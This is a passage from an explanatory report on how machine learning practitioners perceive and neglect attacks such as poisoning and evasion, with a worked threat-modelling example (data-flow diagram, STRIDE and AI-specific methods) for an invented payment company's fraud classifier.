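Even a well-informed team might rank risks in this order. One participant argued that traditional attacks also work against AI systems and still seem to be the most common. A start-up with an unprotected database should probably secure it before worrying about membership inference.

Only seven answers to the open question mentioned poisoning. After reading a description of it, 69 participants gave a reason why it was highly relevant to their work. Some had perhaps never heard of it, and others did not think of it at first. So a team that lists threats from memory will probably miss some that it would take seriously if somebody pointed them out.

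### Why practitioners call an attack relevant or irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences without naming it, asked how relevant it was to the participant's work, and left space for a reason. Two of the researchers then sorted the reasons into categories. These were the most frequent ones, with the number of times each occurred:

| Attack | Reasons for relevance | Reasons for irrelevance |
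|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Applies to the participant's own system (10); harms performance (9); harms safety (9) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14); does not fit the use case (9); no plausible attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Harms performance (11); harms safety (6) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11); does not fit the use case (10); no plausible attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | Would be a data breach (21) | Does not fit the use case (10); the data are not sensitive (9) |
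| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8); harm to the business (5); profit for a competitor (5) | Does not fit the use case (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7); hard to do (4) |

People who considered an attack relevant tended to write about its impact, such as bad decisions, lost money or leaked data, while those who considered it irrelevant mostly argued that it was unlikely because an attacker would have no access or no motive. Two colleagues could therefore agree on all the facts and still give opposite ratings. At the payment company, one engineer might call false disputes very relevant because they could ruin a small shop, and another might call them irrelevant because nobody would bother to file them. The team would make more progress if it estimated impact and likelihood separately.

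Many of the reasons for considering an attack irrelevant are sound if the facts behind them are right. A company that trains a model on its own clinical studies gives outsiders few opportunities to tamper with the data. Membership inference reveals little if the training data are already public. Several participants said their models change too often for a stolen copy to keep its value. This is a better reason to discount theft by a competitor who wants to use the model than theft by an attacker who wants to practise evading it, since a week-old copy of a fraud classifier may still be good enough for practice.

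The claim that outsiders cannot reach the data needs the most checking. Participants gave it more often than any other reason for dismissing poisoning and evasion, but it would be wrong at the payment company, where disputes and attempted payments come from outsiders. A participant who thinks from the perspective of the IT department, which controls who can log in, might overlook both routes. Five of the answers that dismissed evasion referred to the training data, which evasion does not change, so those participants had misunderstood which data the attacker alters.

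The participants also estimated the risk that somebody would attack their AI systems within the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) called it low or very low, and 17.2% called it high or very high. Those who expected an attack tended to rate poisoning and evasion as more relevant. The survey doesn't show whether these estimates were accurate.

Poisoning received the highest average rating, and earlier interviews with 28 organisations had also found it to be the most feared attack. But Grosse and colleagues could not vary the order of the questions, so poisoning always came first. They suspect that participants grew tired and gave lower ratings later on. The earlier interviews make it more likely that poisoning did concern people most, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

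The sample has other weaknesses. Up to 35 of the participants were academics without industry experience, and some people declined to take part because they felt that they knew too little or that the topic did not concern them. As in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, the participants therefore probably know and care more about attacks than practitioners in general.

### Attacks that look like accidents

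Some participants treated attacks as a kind of malfunction. Six of those who rated evasion as relevant said it was not a security issue. One thought it might be a case of overfitting. Another participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. Two participants who worked with self-driving vehicles had seen recognition errors lead to dangerous routes, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

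Grosse and colleagues conclude that their participants conflated security with safety, by which they mean the absence of unintended harmful failures. In some of these cases, the participants may have had good reasons to be unsure. An overfitted model is easier to attack, and the malware example would have looked much the same if somebody had deliberately flooded the training data. The two participants with the vehicles were careful not to assume an attack.

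This confusion can lead a team to choose the wrong response. If the payment company regards successful evasion as ordinary overfitting, it will collect more training data and run larger tests, but a thief may still have a kind of payment that gets through. Limiting attempts per card would do more to stop the thief, but a team that isn't thinking about attackers has little reason to consider it. Conversely, a company that treats every drop in accuracy as an attack could spend weeks looking for a culprit when its customers have just changed their habits.

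The problem is older than machine learning. Grosse and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Loch and others in which managers introducing information systems ranked deliberate threats below accidental ones. They also cite later research by Gross and Rosson, who found that ordinary computer users do not distinguish a system failure from an external attack. Users may not need to, since they need help in either case, but system designers do because the difference affects both the risk estimate and the remedy.

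### Do people who know more about attacks worry more?

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 40 of the 139 participants said they had taken a lecture or intensive course on adversarial machine learning. These 40 gave each of the five attacks a higher average rating than the other 99 did. The last row of the table shows an invented threat, in which altered training data "delete" a model that does not exist yet. The team included it to see whether participants would call even a made-up threat relevant.

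| Threat | Average rating with a course | Average rating without a course |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Invented threat | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The differences are statistically significant for the five real attacks but not for the invented threat. This suggests that the people who had taken a course could tell a possible attack from an impossible one and did not just worry about everything. However, the others also rated the invented threat very low, so the test separates the groups only slightly.

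The way the team calculated the averages may exaggerate the differences. Participants could rate each threat on four levels, from irrelevant to very relevant, or answer that they did not know or did not understand it. The averages include all 139 people, so the team must have given a number to the answers without a rating. The invented threat has an overall average of 0.26 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.85. With the four levels numbered from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4, the spread could be this large around such a low average only if some answers counted as negative numbers.

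People who had not taken a course were probably more likely to answer "I don't know". If that answer counts as −1 and the people who give a rating average 3, each additional 10 percentage points of "I don't know" answers lowers a group's average by 0.4, even if nobody in the group considers the attack less relevant. The reported difference for poisoning is 0.71, so part of the link between knowledge and concern could be a link between knowledge and willingness to give a rating. Comparing the groups without the "I don't know" answers would settle this.

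Even if the link is as strong as it seems, the courses may not have caused it. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg question, because people who worry about attacks have a reason to learn about them. The type of work could also explain both the worry and the learning. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference higher than the rest of the sample. Such companies may face more attackers and employ more people who have studied the subject. The team tested courses and industries separately, so the results don't show how much of the difference would remain within a single industry.

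General training in machine learning was less strongly linked to concern. Participants who had it rated only evasion and membership inference significantly higher. Working with sensitive data did not seem to raise concern. Grosse and colleagues had expected the 18 participants from healthcare to consider membership inference more relevant than the others did, but they did not, although a test with 18 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. Boenisch and colleagues similarly found that people who handle data about individuals were no more aware of attacks.

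Participants who had taken a course considered attacks more relevant, but they did not expect significantly more attacks on their own systems in the coming year, nor did they report having experienced more. This is reasonable, because someone who learns how model stealing works learns something about what is possible but little about whether anyone wants to steal their employer's model.

A higher rating is also not necessarily a better one. An engineer at the payment company who has just learned about membership inference might rate it very relevant, even though the attack would reveal little in this case. With more experience, she might lower that rating and raise her rating for false disputes. Comparing average ratings across many different companies cannot detect this improvement, because the right rating depends on each participant's system.

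### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad and colleagues examined the same link in a survey of 12 professionals. They recruited participants through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for graduates of their university. They report that concern about attacks was connected with experience and education in security and with education in privacy, but not with a background in machine learning.

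Kakkad and colleagues measured what they call concern, apparently by asking how relevant security is to machine learning, from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant". They compared the answers with six kinds of background using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a link. With six independent tests, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction, a common precaution, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008. Only the p-value for privacy education, reported as 0.001, is below that threshold.

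The paper's result of 0.001 comes from a calculation mistake. Five of the 12 participants had studied privacy. Of these five, one called security extremely relevant, three called it moderately relevant, and one called it relevant but without any interdependence between the two fields. Among all 12 participants, four, seven and one gave these answers, respectively. There are 792 ways to choose five people out of 12, and 4 × 35 × 1 = 140 of them produce this division, so the probability is 140 / 792, or 0.177. The formula printed in the paper also gives 0.177.

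Even the correct probability is not yet the result of Fisher's test. The test needs a p-value, which is the probability of a division at least as unlikely as the observed one if there is no link. To obtain it, one adds up the probabilities of all such divisions. Here they cover 582 of the 792 ways, which gives a p-value of 0.73. For the other five backgrounds, the formulas in the paper also give only the probability of a single division. Two of the reported values do not match their formulas, which give 0.012 for experience in security and 0.010 for experience in privacy. The probability of a single division makes a link look stronger than it is, because when there are many possible divisions, each one is improbable. The counts in the paper's appendix lead to these p-values:

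| Background | Value in the paper | p-value from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the p-values is below 0.05, so no link is statistically significant even without the Bonferroni correction. The differences by education were also unexpected. One of the seven people who had studied security called it extremely relevant, compared with three of the five who had not. Three of the four people who had studied machine learning called security extremely relevant, compared with one of the eight who had not. These differences may also be due to chance. The survey neither supports nor rules out a link between a security background and concern,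 because a sample of 12 people is too small to reveal any but a very strong link.

Its answers may also be older than the 2026 publication date suggests, because the team looked for participants at a conference in March 2023. Boenisch and colleagues collected their answers in 2020, and Grosse and colleagues published theirs in 2022. Most of this evidence therefore predates the rapid spread of applications built on language models, and none of the three questionnaires asked about prompt injection. A developer who connects a language model to a company's e-mail today may know much more about attacks from the news than these participants did, or may have no training in machine learning.

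### From concern to action

People who worry about an attack do not always take measures against it. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of up to seven kinds of security measures each participant's organisation used, such as documentation, security tests, an incident plan or a person who reviews the model's decisions. Participants who had taken a course on adversarial machine learning reported 3.45 on average, and the others 2.72. The paper reports the p-value for this difference inconsistently, as 0.0024 in the text, which would be strong evidence, and as 0.05 in the appendix, which is borderline.

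The direction of cause is again unclear. An organisation with many security measures may send its employees on courses, and a course may make employees more aware of the measures around them. The count also treats all measures alike, so a guideline that the payment company writes and the team never reads counts as much as a working limit on disputes.

In a separate analysis, organisations had more security measures if they had used machine learning for longer, or if the participant had experienced an attempt to get around an AI system or expected an attack in the coming year. Organisation size made no difference. Past experience seems the easiest of these factors to interpret as a cause, since people often add protection after an incident. But organisations with more measures may also detect more incidents, and participants may remember accidental failures as attacks.

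Boenisch and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Up to half of their participants had implemented general measures such as access control or the removal of suspicious training data. Far fewer had used methods specific to models, such as adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Many knew of these methods but had not used them. They may have had good reason, since such methods can require substantial resources and may not suit the system.

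All of these studies rely on surveys and interviews. None of the researchers gave several teams the same system to design and then counted the security and failure risks each team named. The comparison between the two kinds of risk therefore depends on people's general statements about work the researchers did not observe, and people may overstate how careful their work is.

Research on ordinary software gives some reason to doubt that knowledge is enough to make developers protect security and privacy. Boenisch and colleagues summarise a survey of around 200 app developers in which awareness of privacy did not predict how well their apps protected it. In experiments on password storage, students who knew about security practices did not always write secure code. Their use of security measures rose significantly only when researchers explicitly asked for them.

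## Why security is left out of design work

The students stored passwords more securely when researchers explicitly asked them to, but machine learning teams seldom receive such a request. Developers who want to protect a model anyway may have no suitable tools, no time and no colleague responsible for security. Two interview studies describe these obstacles in detail.

### Models outside the usual security process

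*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports the earlier interviews with 28 organisations, in which poisoning was the most feared attack. The Microsoft team interviewed the developer in charge of building models at each organisation and the person who secured its infrastructure. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding and fixing flaws during software development. Microsoft developed it after a computer worm exploited a one-line error in its server software in 2001.

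All 28 organisations also said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. But of the 25 that gave a clear answer, only three secured their machine learning systems. The other 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. (In the paper's introduction, the number without tools is 25 of 28, probably because it includes three government organisations that gave no usable answer.) Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten were cybersecurity companies and none were start-ups, so the average company was probably less prepared than these.

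Many organisations expected their suppliers to handle security. Ten rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected providers of such services to supply robust algorithms. Most of the others used toolkits such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Many security analysts were used to ordinary software libraries that large companies had tested, so they assumed that the algorithms in these toolkits had already withstood attacks.

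This assumption can be wrong even for the parts a supplier controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of experts from industry, universities and government, reports that many machine learning libraries favour speed and small gains in performance over security by default. For example, the default functions for processing images often leave a model open to evasion, and replacing them after training can require substantial retraining. No supplier can protect the payment company from false disputes, because only the payment company receives them. If its security team approves the toolkit as it would approve a database, the team has checked the training code but none of the labels.

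Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues compared machine learning with ordinary software and found twelve gaps:

| Stage | Practice in ordinary software | Gap in machine learning in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A searchable catalogue of attack techniques | No comparable catalogue of attacks on models |
| Development | Rules for secure coding | Little guidance on attacks against models |
| Development | Tools that search code for flaws | Some tools for testing models, but hardly any that find flaws without running the code |
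| Development | Logs of important events | No established practice of logging events that reveal an attack on a model |
| Development | Detection rules that analysts share | Analysts cannot see what happens inside machine learning systems |
| Deployment | Automatic security checks whenever code changes | No attack tests among these checks |
| Deployment | Red teams, which attack a system to test it | Very few red teams for AI |
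| Deployment | Centres where outsiders can inspect source code | No equivalent for models and machine learning services |
| Under attack | Numbered vulnerabilities with severity scores | No register, and no agreed way to score them |
| Under attack | Plans for containing an attack | Other systems depend on the model, so isolating it is difficult |
| Under attack | Methods for finding the cause | No agreement on which data and files to examine |
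| Under attack | Patches | No clear way to repair a model and confirm that it still works well |

The sixth gap shows why a company can't just apply its existing process to a model. Weekly retraining changes the fraud classifier but not its code, so a security check that runs only when an engineer changes the code won't cover the new model.

### Learning about the attacks

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited participants on the freelancing platform Upwork without mentioning security, so the study was less likely than the earlier surveys to attract people who already cared about it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues group the barriers into learning about attacks, assessing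 one's own system, and putting defences in place.

Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, since the field produces more new work than anyone can follow. These requirements rarely included attacks on models. Only one participant, who worked in defence intelligence, recalled a task that involved such attacks, and even then the team often had to raise the subject with its clients. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Some participants had earned security certificates because clients demanded them, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on models.

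Participants who looked for information found research papers hard to read and even harder to apply. Others had heard about the attacks by chance, on podcasts or social media, which covered little about defences. Three participants had come across the subject at university and could each name at least one threat, but none of the three could describe a defence in concrete terms. Some participants thought that security had nothing to do with their field.

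At the payment company, this barrier would affect the design from the start. The fraud department writes the project brief and asks for a target accuracy, a response time and a launch date. Its staff know a lot about stolen cards but have never heard of poisoning. So when the engineers decide how to turn disputes into labels, they discuss missing data and delays but not who might file a false dispute.

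### Assessing one's own model

Most participants tested their models for accuracy, but only one tested for vulnerability to attack, and none monitored a live model for attacks. Some tried unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or complicated sentences. One invited his colleagues to break the model and offered a treat to anyone who succeeded. Such tests may reveal some of the weaknesses an attacker would use, but they are a poor substitute for a systematic search for the most damaging input.

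Two participants had considered attacks but wrongly concluded that their systems were safe. One worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models, but he believed that evasion required access to the company's internal servers. The other, who worked in banking, relied on the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. But the bank's clients could query those models, so a dishonest client could try to extract private information without breaking in.

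The first mistake could lead the payment company to omit a useful safeguard. A team that believes evasion requires server access will spend its security budget on protecting the servers and see no reason to limit the number of attempts per card.

### Responsibility for the model and its labels

Attacks on machine learning often involve several departments, but the participants knew little about other departments' work. Data scientists could not say how colleagues had collected or cleaned the data, and a data engineer did not know what the models needed. Several participants considered the data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. One said that his team and the security team lived in "two different sets of worlds".

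Only one participant had a dedicated team for attacks on models. When asked who should implement defences or be responsible for a breach, others named the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers or the owner of the company. A few had taken precautions on their own initiative, such as deleting private information from a dataset, but others did only what their employer had assigned.

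Suppose the payment company works in the same way. The model team assumes that the security team covers the classifier, because it reviews every new system. The security team checks the servers, the access rights and the toolkit, and approves the system. Nobody on the security team knows how to test whether 30 false disputes could bias the classifier against a small shop. The approval therefore covers only what the security team could test, but the model team takes it to include the model. Musser and colleagues warn that assessing such weaknesses takes different expertise from ordinary cybersecurity, and that companies should not give the task to existing security teams without more training and resources.

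Nobody is responsible for the labels. Customer service receives the disputes, and its managers measure how quickly it settles them. Data engineers copy the results into a table, and the model team trains on that table. Customer service knows that some disputes are false but doesn't know that they influence the classifier, and the model team doesn't know how easy disputes are to file. An engineer might need a few days to add a cap on the influence of any one shop's disputes, but it is nobody's job to propose one.

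Mink and colleagues set out to identify barriers, not to measure how common they are. Their sample probably affects the findings on responsibility most, because people who also freelance may have less contact with a company's security team than other employees do. The study may therefore exaggerate how isolated employees are from security teams. The evidence on missing tools and skills is stronger, because the 2020 interviews found the same problem in large organisations and included their security staff.

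### Accuracy, deadlines and attacks that never happen

Even a team that knows about an attack and has the authority to prevent it may have reasons not to. One participant said that his project deadlines were so short that he had no time or energy for defences. Another estimated that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a year. A participant who made financial forecasts expected his client to reject any loss of accuracy, because less accurate forecasts cost money. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of programmers who use AI coding assistants, also reports that several participants described pressure to deliver code quickly, which discouraged the extra effort that security required.

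An example with invented numbers shows how measurement can influence the decision. Suppose a more robust classifier would stop 680 frauds a week instead of 700. At an average of 100 euros per fraud, the company would lose 2,000 euros more a week, or 104,000 euros a year. Without the defence, a successful evasion attack would let 200 extra frauds through each week for six weeks and cost 120,000 euros. The defence would halve this loss, which saves 60,000 euros per attack. The company would break even at

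104,000 / 60,000 ≈ 1.7 attacks a year

If it expects fewer attacks than this, leaving out the defence saves money. If it expects three, the defence would prevent losses of 180,000 euros a year at a cost of 104,000. But the weekly report would show 20 more missed frauds with the defence, and the prevented losses would not appear anywhere. A manager whose bonus depends on the weekly number would have a reason to reject the defence in both cases.

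The workshop participants saw this problem throughout the field. Musser and colleagues write that academics, companies and government researchers all have incentives to treat small gains in performance scores as the main sign of progress, and that no established process exists for weighing security against performance. Their report is not fully independent of the 2020 interviews, because Siva Kumar helped organise the workshop.

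Teams may leave out even safeguards that take little effort because they lack time, or because they have trouble finding them. Many participants in the study by Mink and colleagues said they would look for a ready-made tool, but none of them knew of any, although several existed.

### Neglect or judgement

Some teams may leave out protection against these attacks because they have judged other risks more urgent, and many systems may not need a robust model. One security analyst in the 2020 interviews said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

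Official figures on ordinary attacks give this view some support. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the previous year. Among businesses with a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and only about 5% put it above £4,000 (DSIT, 2026). These amounts are the businesses' own estimates. They do not show what an attack on a model would cost, and a payment company has more to lose than a typical business.

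A missing defence looks the same whether a team rejected it or never considered it. A written decision from before any incident would help to distinguish the two, if it describes a specific attack, estimates its likelihood and impact, gives the cost of the defence and names the person who accepted the risk. If the payment company dismissed poisoning in such a record because "outsiders cannot reach the data", somebody did make a judgement, but based it on a false claim. Comparing many teams would also help. If teams decide by judgement, those whose systems are open to outsiders should have more defences than the others, whereas neglect would leave both groups with few.

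The two interview studies contain more signs of neglect. Participants who had never heard of the attacks cannot have weighed them, although a manager may have done so without telling them. The 22 organisations that wanted guidance do not seem to have settled the question either. But only six of the 28 were willing to assign staff, perhaps because the rest had compared these attacks with other threats and ranked them lower.

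DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed only 50 companies that sell AI security services, and only those that reported low client interest were asked to explain it. They mostly said that clients did not prioritise security, underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. Any of these could reflect neglect or a reasonable decision, and sellers have an incentive to call a refusal a mistake.

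### Who is responsible for AI security in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence suggests that more organisations now check the security of AI, but it is less clear who is responsible. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey of 804 executives, academics and public-sector specialists, nearly twice as many respondents as a year earlier had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, according to AB magazine. These respondents are probably better informed than most companies. In the more representative DSIT breaches survey, 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of these had security practices to manage its risks.

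An earlier survey for the same department gives a higher figure. Nearly half of the businesses had no security practices specifically for AI, which implies that about half did (IFF Research, 2025). In that survey, 68% of businesses already used AI and the rest planned to, while the later figure includes businesses that were only considering it, so the difference does not show that practices have declined.

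The figures on who was responsible for AI security come from Proofpoint (2025), which surveyed 275 security and business leaders. Proofpoint sells security products, so its figures should carry less weight. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*, chief information officers led AI security in 29% of the organisations, chief data officers in 17% and infrastructure teams in 15%. Heads of information security came fourth, so they led it in at most 15%. A model team might expect to find the person in charge in the security department, but that person often worked elsewhere.

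Lack of expertise is also a problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of people who monitor companies for attacks, many admitted that they did not understand what language models can do. They were talking about models used for security work, but a team that does not understand its own tools will probably struggle to test another department's model.

The barriers may therefore have shrunk for organisations that now have a process, but the problems of expertise and responsibility seem to persist. Much of the newer evidence is about AI tools that companies buy or language models that their employees use. It does not show whether companies that train their own models have made anyone responsible for labels from outsiders.

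## Finding the threats in a system design

Whoever is responsible for a model's security needs a list of attacks to consider. In threat modelling, the team makes this list by going through the design step by step and noting how someone could attack each part, rather than relying on memory. This can start before anyone has written code, while the design is still easy to change.

### Drawing the fraud classifier

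The team first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that pass between them. It adds trust boundaries, which are lines that data cross when they come from someone the team does not control. The payment company's diagram would contain these flows:

| Flow | From and to | Data | Influence of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardholders and shops to scoring | Payment attempts | Direct |
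| 2 | Scoring to shops | Approval or refusal | They see the answer |
| 3 | Scoring to payment records | Features and scores | Through flow 1 |
| 4 | Cardholders to customer service | Disputes | Direct |
| 5 | Shops to customer service | Evidence against disputes | Direct |
| 6 | Customer service to training table | Fraud labels | Through flows 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Analysts to training table | Labels for blocked payments | Through flow 1 |
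| 8 | Training table to training and testing | Labelled payments | Through flows 1, 4 and 5 |
| 9 | Makers of software libraries to training | Code | Direct |
| 10 | Training to scoring | A new model every week | Through flows 1, 4, 5 and 9 |

Flows 1, 4, 5 and 9 bring data across the trust boundary. In ordinary software, a company can check data there and then treat them as safe. For example, the dispute form can reject a payment number that does not exist. But a false dispute passes all such checks because its format is correct, and customer service then copies it into the training table. The team therefore has to trace outsiders' data past the boundary to everything the data influence, including the model.

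Microsoft gave its own teams similar advice. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell engineers to include training data stores in any threat model and to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider.

The team also lists its assets, the things it needs to protect. Any payment company would list card numbers and passwords. A machine learning team should add the labels, the features, the trained model, the test results and the blocking threshold. The threshold is easy to forget, but an intruder who raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 lets more fraud through without changing the model.

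### The same questions at every element

At each process, store and flow, the team asks a fixed set of questions, so that the result depends less on what somebody happens to remember. These five would do for a start:

1. Who can supply, change or delay the data here?
2. What could they gain, or whom could they harm?
3. What could an outsider learn from what comes out?
4. How would the company notice?
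5. What could go wrong here without an attacker?

Any account holder can file a dispute (flow 4) through the ordinary form. Most who do so want a refund, but a shop owner could use disputes to harm a competitor. The person who files a dispute learns whether it succeeded but nothing about scores. The company would probably not notice a campaign against a shop, since nobody counts disputes per shop. Even without an attacker, a shop will attract mistaken disputes if it appears on card statements under a name customers don't recognize.

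Marshall and colleagues list many such questions for security reviews. One that fits this example is how the team would attack its sources of training data if it wanted to harm a competitor.

The team turns each plausible answer into an entry that names the attacker, the goal, the access needed and the consequence. Going through the whole diagram might give these eight:

| Element | Attacker and goal | Access needed | Consequence | Accidental failure at the same element |
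|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes (flow 4) | A shop owner recruits account holders to harm a competitor | The ordinary dispute form | The classifier blocks the competitor's honest customers | Customers do not recognise the shop's name and dispute real purchases |
| Evidence against disputes (flow 5) | A dishonest shop wants its fraudulent sales to count as honest | The ordinary route for contesting a dispute | The classifier learns to approve fraud at that shop | Customer service attaches a delivery record to the wrong dispute |
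| Payment attempts (flow 1) | A thief varies payments until one passes | Stolen cards | Fraud goes through, and the thief repeats it | Shopping habits change and the classifier misses more fraud |
| Approvals and refusals (flow 2) | A gang collects answers to build a copy of the model | Many cards, or a shop that cooperates | The gang practises evasion in private | A faulty update shows exact scores to shops |
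| Analysts' labels (flow 7) | A bribed analyst marks an accomplice's frauds as honest | An account in the labelling tool | The classifier approves similar payments | Unclear instructions lead analysts to label the same case differently |
| Software libraries (flow 9) | A criminal plants a backdoor through an update | Control of a library maker's account | Payments with the trigger always pass | An update changes a default setting and shifts all scores |
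| Model and threshold (flow 10) | An intruder replaces the model or raises the threshold | Permission to change the live system | Most fraud goes through until somebody notices | An engineer installs an old model by mistake |
| Scoring | An extortionist floods the service with payments | Automated purchases at many online shops | Payments wait, or pass without a score | Holiday shopping overloads the service |

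The rows are not ranked, because the table contains no likelihoods or costs. The table omits membership inference because it would reveal little about this company's customers, and the team should record that reason too.

The last column helps the company choose safeguards. A cap on the influence of any one shop's disputes reduces the damage from both a campaign and a confusing shop name. A limit on attempts per card slows a thief but does nothing about a change in shopping habits, so the company needs a separate measure for that.

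### STRIDE and its six classes

Many teams use a ready-made scheme instead of inventing their own questions. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg defined at Microsoft, in 1999 according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. Its name is made of the initials of six classes of threat. Each class violates one property that a secure system should have:

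| Class | What the attacker does | Property violated | Example at the payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as somebody else | Authenticity | A thief logs in as a cardholder and files disputes |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | An intruder edits the training table |
| Repudiation | Removes evidence in order to deny an action | Non-repudiation | An analyst deletes the record of who labelled a payment |
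| Information disclosure | Obtains secret data | Confidentiality | A shop obtains exact scores |
| Denial of service | Uses up the resources a service needs | Availability | An extortionist floods the scoring service |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond their own | Authorisation | A customer service employee gains the right to replace the model |

STRIDE also specifies which classes to consider for which kind of element. At a data store, for instance, an analyst looks for information disclosure.

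The false dispute fits none of the six STRIDE classes well. The account holder uses her own name, has permission to file disputes, and leaves a complete record. Most STRIDE classes describe someone doing what the system does not allow, but many attacks on machine learning break no access rule. The same problem arises when a thief changes the time and amount of a payment until it passes. Using the stolen card is spoofing, but STRIDE has no obvious class for searching for a gap in the classifier.

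Specialists have extended the STRIDE classes to cover such attacks in different ways. Marshall and colleagues compare evasion to elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains control over the model's answer, and indiscriminate poisoning to denial of service. Other extensions treat changed labels as tampering. The choice of class matters little for finding threats, as long as somebody writes the attack down, but it matters more if the class determines the safeguard, because the usual remedies for tampering do not stop a false dispute.

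### Four methods made for AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents STRIDE-AI, a method that starts from the system's assets. For each asset, the team writes down what it is supposed to do, what it needs from other assets, and how it could fail. The team then identifies which property each failure violates, and this determines the STRIDE class. The questions about failure, such as what has gone wrong with the asset in the past and how somebody could misuse it, come from failure mode and effects analysis, which the military and the aerospace industry used long before machine learning teams did.

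The fraud labels, for example, should identify fraudulent payments for the model. They fail to do so if somebody deletes or flips enough of them, or adds enough false ones. These changes violate integrity, so the team classifies the threat as tampering. The team then draws a threat tree, a diagram of the conditions under which the threat could occur.

Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their measurements digitally, so an outsider cannot easily insert false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures do not protect them. An attacker with access to that platform could flip the labels of genuine measurements.

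STRIDE-AI also redefines the six properties for machine learning. A training set is confidential if an outsider who observes the model can learn no more about any one entry than from a model trained with a random entry in its place, which is a precise standard for membership inference. The definition of integrity is less helpful because it forbids only changes and additions by "unauthorized third parties", and the account holder with the false dispute is authorised. A team could miss this threat if it checks only the definition, but should find it by working through the failure questions.

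*Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), from the telecoms company Ericsson, presents a method for AI that a mobile network offers to its customers. As Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, the analyst draws an ordinary data-flow diagram, sorts the assets into data, model, environment and process, and looks up a list of STRIDE threats and remedies for each group. This takes less work than deriving threats from failures, but the analyst depends on the list.

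ADMIn (attacks on dataset, model and input), by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), starts from known attacks. A team using it draws the development process, from requirements to monitoring, removes the steps that its system does not have, and checks which attacks from the research literature apply to the remaining steps. Kumar and colleagues argue that asset-based methods suit developers but may not suit organisations that buy AI software. They also think research is easier to connect with practice if the method and the research both focus on attacks.

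*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents the fourth method, ThreatFinderAI, which automates the search. The user names the most important asset and the property it needs, then draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for things such as training data or a model. The tool identifies the assets by their symbols and retrieves matching threats from three public catalogues. The user then selects the relevant threats, looks up safeguards, and can estimate losses.

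A related proposal, *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), separates the description of the system from the catalogue of attacks. Defenders record which powers an attacker could gain over each asset, through either their own product or third-party components. Software then compares these powers with the requirements of each known attack. When researchers publish a new attack, the defenders add its requirements to the catalogue and repeat the comparison. For the payment company, one such power would be "can add fraud labels through disputes", and the software would list every attack that needs only this power.

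### Sources of further questions

The catalogues are useful even to a team that adopts none of these methods. The architectural risk analysis by McGraw and colleagues sorts its 78 risks by the nine components of a generic system: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm (which applies the model to new inputs) and outputs. A team can match its own diagram to these components and read the risks for each. McGraw and colleagues consider data the most important part of a system to secure, ahead of the learning algorithm.

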